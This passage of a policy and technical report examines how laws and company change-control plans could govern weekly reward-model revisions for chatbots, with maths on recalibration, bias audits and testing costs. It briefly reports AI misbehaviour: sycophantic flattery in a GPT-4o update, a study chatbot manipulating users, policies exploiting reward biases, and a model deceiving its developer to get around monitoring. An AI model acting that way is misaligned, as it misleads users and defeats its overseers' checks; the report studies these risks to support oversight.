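The requirements in the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, depend instead on the effect of a change. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the revision before releasing the changed model. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

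Under the Code, the chatbot company could release about 26 versions between routine reports, provided that none of them undermined its case on systemic risk. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Code also lists harmful manipulation, which might cover a chatbot that learned to distort its users' beliefs on a large scale but probably wouldn't cover ordinary flattery.

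### Three state laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial. The chatbot company could therefore set its own threshold, and one based on dangerous capabilities would exclude nearly all its weekly updates.

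New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, differ from California's law mainly in their reporting deadlines and audit requirements. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

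These laws address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A badly revised reward could encourage a model to deceive its developer to get around monitoring, but SB 53 treats such deception as a critical incident only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI's sycophantic update nor Composer's needless questions would have come close to posing such a risk.

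The Illinois audits could do more, since an auditor inside the company might see how it revises its reward. But with one audit a year, 51 of the 52 versions would be introduced and replaced between audits. If auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, they will have little reason to look at a reward model that the framework doesn't mention.

### Regulating behaviour or the training signal

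All these laws focus on the system people use, and for good reasons. Harm comes from the system's answers and rankings, not from scores inside a training run. The same reward can produce systems that behave quite differently, depending on how strongly the developer optimizes for it. Regulators and outside researchers can also test a deployed system without access to the company's training code.

A law about reward models would also be easy to avoid, because a company could switch to a method that doesn't need them, such as direct preference optimization. CERRE warns against technical thresholds that favour one technology over another. It also fears that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. Requiring approval for every reward model revision would have that effect on a company that makes revisions weekly.

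The argument for regulating the training signal is that behavioural tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and standard tests missed the manipulation by Williams and colleagues' chatbot. In both cases, knowing that user ratings had entered the reward would have given a reviewer reason to look for flattery and manipulation. When a new version comes out every week, knowing what changed in the reward also helps a tester decide what to check first.

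The training signal also outlasts any one version. If the company withdraws a bad release but keeps the reward that produced it, the next release will tend to have the same fault.

Behaviour is the better basis for deciding whether a version may stay in use, because a reviewer can't tell from a reward model's parameters whether the resulting policy will be safe. The arguments for regulating the reward signal are arguments for disclosing it, and they apply equally to training methods that have no separate reward model. The Commission could provide for this disclosure under the existing AI Act by specifying in guidance that "what the system is designed to optimise for" includes each source of feedback, its weight and the date of every revision. Inspectors could then compare this record with the system's behaviour, and weekly updates wouldn't need permission.

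## What a change-control plan for a reward model would contain

Inspectors can do more with a disclosed reward if the company has also committed in advance to a plan that states which changes it may make, how it will test them and when it must stop. The FDA asks manufacturers for such plans, and a reward model could have one too. The table compares the cases the plan would have to cover.

| Case | What changed | How automatically | Outside truth available | What detected trouble | Time to reversal |
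|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung transplant model | One, two or all 15 parameters | On a schedule, or when a statistical test chose | Deaths within a year | The next patients' outcomes | None, since it was a replay |
| Intensive care models | All parameters | Simulated retraining | Deaths, altered by treatment | Comparison with the original model | None, since it was a simulation |
| GPT-4o | A new reward signal, with other changes | Staff decided | None for sycophancy | Expert testers, whom managers overruled, then behaviour after release | About three days to a partial fix, five to full rollback |
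| Composer | The policy, and sometimes its reward | Policy every five hours, reward by hand | Benchmark tasks | Monitoring of the editing rate, for one of two faults | Not published |
| SAVE | Reward model and policy | At every training step | None during training | Benchmarks afterwards | None, since it had no users |
| G-CAST | Reward rules and policy | A monitor opened each revision | Tool outputs, reference answers, audits | The reliability check | Failed candidates never replaced the previous pair |

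In both products where a fault is known to have reached users, the training signals were poor indicators of it. A plan therefore has to name measures that training does not optimize and give someone the power to act on them.

### Where the medical analogy weakens

The transplant researchers could look up which patients had died within a year, but when someone asks a chatbot how to comfort a friend, no later event shows which answer was best. People can only judge the answers, and their judgements differ. Medicine has similar cases, such as the blood test for cancer that Feng and colleagues describe, where doctors define the disease differently and some patients never get a definite answer. Some of a chatbot's work, such as arithmetic and code, is easier to check. A plan should therefore state how answers to each kind of request can be checked, and allow less automation where there is only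 opinion to go on.

The other difference is harder to work around. Training changes a policy so that it gets higher scores, whereas patients don't change to get a better prediction. Suppose a reward model scores plain answers at 0.7, which is their true quality, and confident wrong answers at 0.9, when their true quality is 0.3. With τ = 0.1 in the formula for the trained policy, training multiplies the odds of a confident wrong answer by e², or 7.4. If such answers made up 0.1% of the policy's output before training, they rise to 0.7%, which few users would notice, but if they made up 20%, they rise to 65%.

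The reward model is the same in both cases, so a developer can't predict which result to expect by testing the reward model alone. The developer has to train a policy on the revised reward and examine what the policy writes. A hospital, by contrast, can estimate how a risk model will perform on future patients by testing it on a representative sample.

### What recalibration does to a reward

Recalibration was the safest update for the transplant model, but it often has no effect on a reward model, because a constant added to every score cancels out when two scores are compared.

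Rescaling can cancel as well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores several answers to the same question and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a developer doubles the scores and adds 5, they become 7, 9 and 11, but the advantages stay the same. *ViRA* (2026) proves that advantages are unchanged by any shift and any positive rescaling, even if the shift and rescaling differ between groups of answers.

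Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation; *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that the division can hide how much responses differ in quality. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 show a much larger difference than scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but after the division both groups have the same advantages. Without the division, rescaling the scores changes how strongly each update affects the policy.

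Rescaling matters most when a developer adds several signals together before computing advantages. If the general reward model scores the honest and flattering answers from the first section twice as far apart as it should, its calibration slope is 0.5, and the obvious correction is to halve its scores.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| General model, before recalibration | 1.6 | 1.0 |
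| General model, after recalibration | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Predicted user rating, unchanged | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total before | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Total after | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The general model still ranks the answers the same way and its probabilities are more accurate, but training now favours flattery, even though nobody has edited a weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the signal with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides the total by.

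Normalizing each signal separately before adding them, as the GDPO method does, makes the result independent of each signal's scale. Shifting every score by the same amount can still matter if the reward uses a cutoff. For example, if user ratings count only when the general score is at least 0.7, subtracting 0.15 from every general score lowers an answer from 0.8 to 0.65, so its user ratings no longer count.

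A correction that varies with the answer, such as one that lowers the scores of long answers, can change rankings, so it can help or harm. It is the closest counterpart to a useful recalibration, but it needs the same tests as any other revision. Some recalibrations have no effect and others change what the policy learns, so a plan would be wrong to treat them all as harmless adjustments and approve them untested.

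### Auditing the reward model and the policy it trains

The simplest audit of a reward model compares matched answers that differ in one respect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way. For school maths problems, it compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words first with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a wordier version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest of the five preferred longer answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized wordy correct answers instead.

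The researchers also put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included such a phrase, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain.

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. For uncertainty, they found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted each activation's component along it. The method also worked for length and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles, which were too complex. This kind of correction is attractive for a change-control plan because it has a name and a purpose and is easy to undo.

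Other audits are broader. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether realistic changes to the comparisons significantly weaken a reward model's preferences. Of the 26 models it examined, one had significant problems with seven of ten kinds of change and another with none. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases nobody has named yet. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six suspicious preferences, including those for padding and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning against such preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability.

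All these methods test the reward model on previously collected answers. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on such comparisons may not match performance in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows one reason why. Four reward models tended to prefer unbiased answers in a direct test. But when they chose among answers from a policy whose biased answers were also better written, they gave the biased ones higher average scores.

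Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A developer who removes one bias from a reward and checks the result on a fixed set of answers cannot tell from that check whether the fix succeeded, succeeded with a side effect, moved the problem to another bias, or overcorrected. The proof uses four cases, one for each outcome, that differ only in the starting policy. Because all four have identical data on the fixed set, including the true quality of every answer, no score computed from that set can distinguish them, however large it is.

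Their experiment shows how this can happen. They trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

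The second half of the proof shows that measuring true quality and the other known biases in the policies trained before and after the fix is enough to tell the four results apart. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a revised reward on at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy each time. None of the 30 published bias fixes they surveyed came with all the evidence needed. Their method covers only biases that someone has thought to measure, and measuring true quality still requires human judgement or an answer key.

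### A plan for a weekly chatbot

The hypothetical chatbot company from the previous section retrains its reward model every Monday and releases a new policy every Thursday. The thresholds in the plan below are illustrative. No study has established the right values for a chatbot, so the company would have to set its own from past data.

| Proposed change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model on new comparisons from the same sources | Permitted weekly, if the new pair passes every test |
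| Change a signal's weight | Permitted up to 0.05 in total between full reviews |
| Shift or rescale one signal | Permitted, with the same tests as retraining |
| Correct one named bias | Permitted, with extra tests for other biases |
| Add a signal, such as user ratings | Outside the plan, so it needs a full review |
| Replace human graders with an AI judge | Outside the plan, so it needs a full review |
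| Train the reward model only on its own grades | Forbidden |
| Train on the anchor set, or move a threshold after seeing a result | Forbidden |

Under these rules, OpenAI would have needed a full review to add thumbs-up data. A series of small weight changes would also need a full review once they added up to more than 0.05.

For the **anchor set**, the company draws about 1,500 new comparisons each week from real requests, using answers from the current and candidate policies. Raters choose the better answer without knowing which version wrote it. The company also keeps 1,000 comparisons from the first release and has new raters judge 200 of them again every quarter. If their choices differ from the original ones, tastes have changed. If their choices match but the reward model's have changed, the reward model has drifted. A separate sample covers conversations with users who may be especially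 susceptible to harmful advice, because an overall average would hide their results. The staff who train the reward model learn only whether a version passed.

**Comparisons between versions.** On the new comparisons, a candidate reward model may be at most 2 percentage points less accurate than each of the first, previous and best versions so far. Including the best version closes the gap in the FDA's two comparisons. The same rule applies to the policy, with human graders comparing its answers with those of the three earlier policies.

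**Monitoring and audit triggers.** Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. To avoid this, the plan specifies an action for every measure.

| Measure | Illustrative trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on the week's new comparisons | 3 points below its level at release | Pause updates |
| Calibration intercept, with the newer policy's answer always first | Below −0.2 | Audit the reward for exploitation |
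| Spread of each signal's scores | Changes by over 10% | Recheck the effective weights before training |
| Average length or stated confidence | Changes by over 10% | Block release until people have reviewed a sample |
| Agreement with users' false statements | Rises by 2 points | Block release |
| Users' approval | Rises by over 5% in one release | Look for flattery before expanding the release |
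| Serious harm to a susceptible user | One confirmed case linked to the update | Restore the previous pair |

An intercept of −0.2 means that people prefer the newer policy's answer only 45% of the time when the reward model predicts an even split. With 1,500 comparisons, the sampling error in the intercept is about 0.05, so chance alone would rarely set off this trigger.

**Approving and restoring the pair.** The company approves a reward model only together with a policy trained on it, as G-CAST does. To learn more about the reward model itself, the company can also use it to train a fresh policy from an earlier checkpoint. When Wang and colleagues did this with SAVE's revised reward model, the fresh policy did better than one trained on the original.

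If a release fails, the company restores both the earlier reward model and the earlier policy. Restoring only one would leave either the faulty reward model or the faulty policy's habits in place. The company also has to restore the signal weights and set aside any feedback collected while the faulty policy was live. Feng and colleagues' 2019 approval rules don't cover rollback because they assume that a company never returns to an older version. Staff should rehearse a rollback every quarter and be able to finish one within 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI took.

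The company keeps a log of every candidate, including rejected ones. Each entry contains the reason for the change, its predicted effect, the sources and weights of all signals, the test results, who approved it, and the digests of both models. The reasons can follow the format of a Reward Report, and an outside party can hold the log's latest digest.

**Who may halt updates.** Monitoring software can pause updates automatically, and any expert tester or member of the safety staff can pause them without a product manager's consent. Restarting takes two people, at least one from outside the product team. Under this rule, the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" could have paused the update. Pausing also disrupts less here than in medicine, because a chatbot keeps answering while its updates are paused. When one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic,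 its doctors were left without them, according to ACP Internist.

Before adopting the plan, the company could replay several months of stored feedback through it to see which past releases it would have stopped. The intensive care researchers likewise recommend simulating a model's updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

### The cost of testing every release

Suppose the company wanted to revise its reward model as often as Cursor can release Composer, every five hours. That makes about 34 updates a week. With a weekly error budget of 0.2, the largest expected number of bad approvals, each test gets 0.2/34, or about 0.006. (Even this budget would allow up to ten bad approvals a year.)

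The test must show that the new reward model is less than 2 percentage points worse than the old one at choosing the answer people prefer. The number of comparisons it needs is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²

where m is the margin of 0.02 and d is the share of discordant judgements, meaning comparisons in which exactly one of the two versions is right. If d is 10%, most comparisons don't help to tell the versions apart. The value of z₁ depends on the permitted error and is 2.52 for 0.006. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. The result is 11.3 × 0.10/0.0004, or about 2,800 fresh comparisons for each test and 95,000 a week. At two minutes each, that would keep about 80 people busy full time.

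Mistakes by the graders further increase the number of comparisons each test needs. If graders choose the wrong answer in 20% of the discordant comparisons, a real loss of 2 points looks like a loss of 1.2 points. The company would then have to use 1.2 points as its margin, and each test would need about 7,800 comparisons.

### Cheaper ways to test

Releasing the reward model less often reduces testing the most. One revision a week, tested at the 5% level, needs about 1,500 comparisons and allows at most 2.6 bad approvals a year on average. The policy can still change more often than the reward model, which matters because Jackson and colleagues warn that training on feedback about older versions of a policy makes over-optimization more likely. Each policy release under an unchanged reward model would still need behavioural tests, but not a new test of the reward model.

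The company can also skip human grading for most pairs. If both versions choose the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a human judgement can't change the difference in their accuracy. Staff can run both versions on 2,800 unlabelled pairs and send graders only the 280 or so on which they disagree. Even 34 tests a week would then need about 9,500 human judgements instead of 95,000. Graders should still check a random sample of the other pairs to catch mistakes that both versions share. Comparing a candidate with the first version will also need more judgements, since the two will disagree more often as updates accumulate.

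The plan can also sort changes into tiers by how often the new version disagrees with the old one. If they disagree on fewer than 2% of pairs, the new version can't be more than 2 points less accurate on that kind of pair, whichever answers people would have preferred. A small update could therefore skip human grading if the company measures disagreement from the last version people tested. If the company measured from the previous version instead, 34 updates that each changed 1% of choices could all skip grading and together change up to a third of choices in a week. Even a small change can matter a lot if the policy learns to exploit it, so the company would still need to test the policy.

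Another option is to reuse one set of comparisons for several pass-or-fail tests, with the safeguards that Feng and colleagues developed in 2022. With 34 tests, the plan must guard against about 17 billion possible sequences of results and divide the budget of 0.2 equally among them. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of sequences, so by the same formula, about 14,000 comparisons would be enough for the whole week. That is a seventh of the number needed if each test used fresh comparisons.

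Specifying the update procedure in advance can reduce this further. In the extreme case, where test results influence nothing, the company would correct for 34 tests instead of 17 billion, and about 2,800 comparisons would be enough for all of them. A live chatbot can't quite meet that condition, because an approved reward model shapes the next policy, whose answers become the next training data. Feng and colleagues also applied their methods to 15 updates of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, reusing data from 500 intensive care admissions. The method with a specified plan again did best, though its advantage was smaller than in the simulation. In every case the guarantee covers only people like those in the test set, so the company would still need new comparisons as requests change.

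For testing the policy, an AI judge can do much of the grading if people keep checking it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into the grades a trusted source would give. For each new policy or period, they collect a few trusted grades and test whether

average of (trusted grade − grade predicted from the judge's score) = 0

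If the average error differs significantly from zero, the developer must recalibrate the judge or stop relying on its absolute scores. In a test on 4,961 prompts and five policies, the method used trusted grades for 5% of the data and ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy, which the judge overrated by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the trusted grades, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree. Errors can also cancel out to an average of zero, for example if the judge overrates flattery and underrates hesitation. This check would be a good additional trigger for the weekly chatbot, but it could not replace the separate measures of confidence and sycophancy.

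### Whether the plan would slow repairs

The main objection to a plan like this is that it delays good changes along with bad ones. A company that discovers a harmful behavior on Friday, for example, won't want to wait until Thursday to fix it. Feng and colleagues' 2019 simulations support this objection, since caution was a disadvantage when a developer's proposals were reliably good.

Most emergency measures don't require a new reward model. OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt and its rollback of the model update are examples. The plan should authorize staff to pause training, restore an earlier version or edit the system prompt immediately, and test afterwards. An emergency prompt could expire after a week unless it has passed the ordinary tests, so that temporary fixes don't become permanent without review.

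The waiting period would apply to permanent repairs to the reward, where haste is riskier. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a simple length penalty that looked sensible worked as intended but made the model less accurate.

The objection is strongest when the version a company would restore has the same fault, as GPT-4o's did. The plan could then allow a faster route, where two authorized people approve a revised pair after it is tested on the known fault and on the measures that can block a release. The company would offer the pair to 5% of users first and finish the full tests within a week. It should record how often staff use this route and how long repairs that turn out well wait on the ordinary one. Frequent use of the faster route would suggest that the weekly tests are missing something. Long waits for good repairs would be a reason to loosen a threshold at the next full review.
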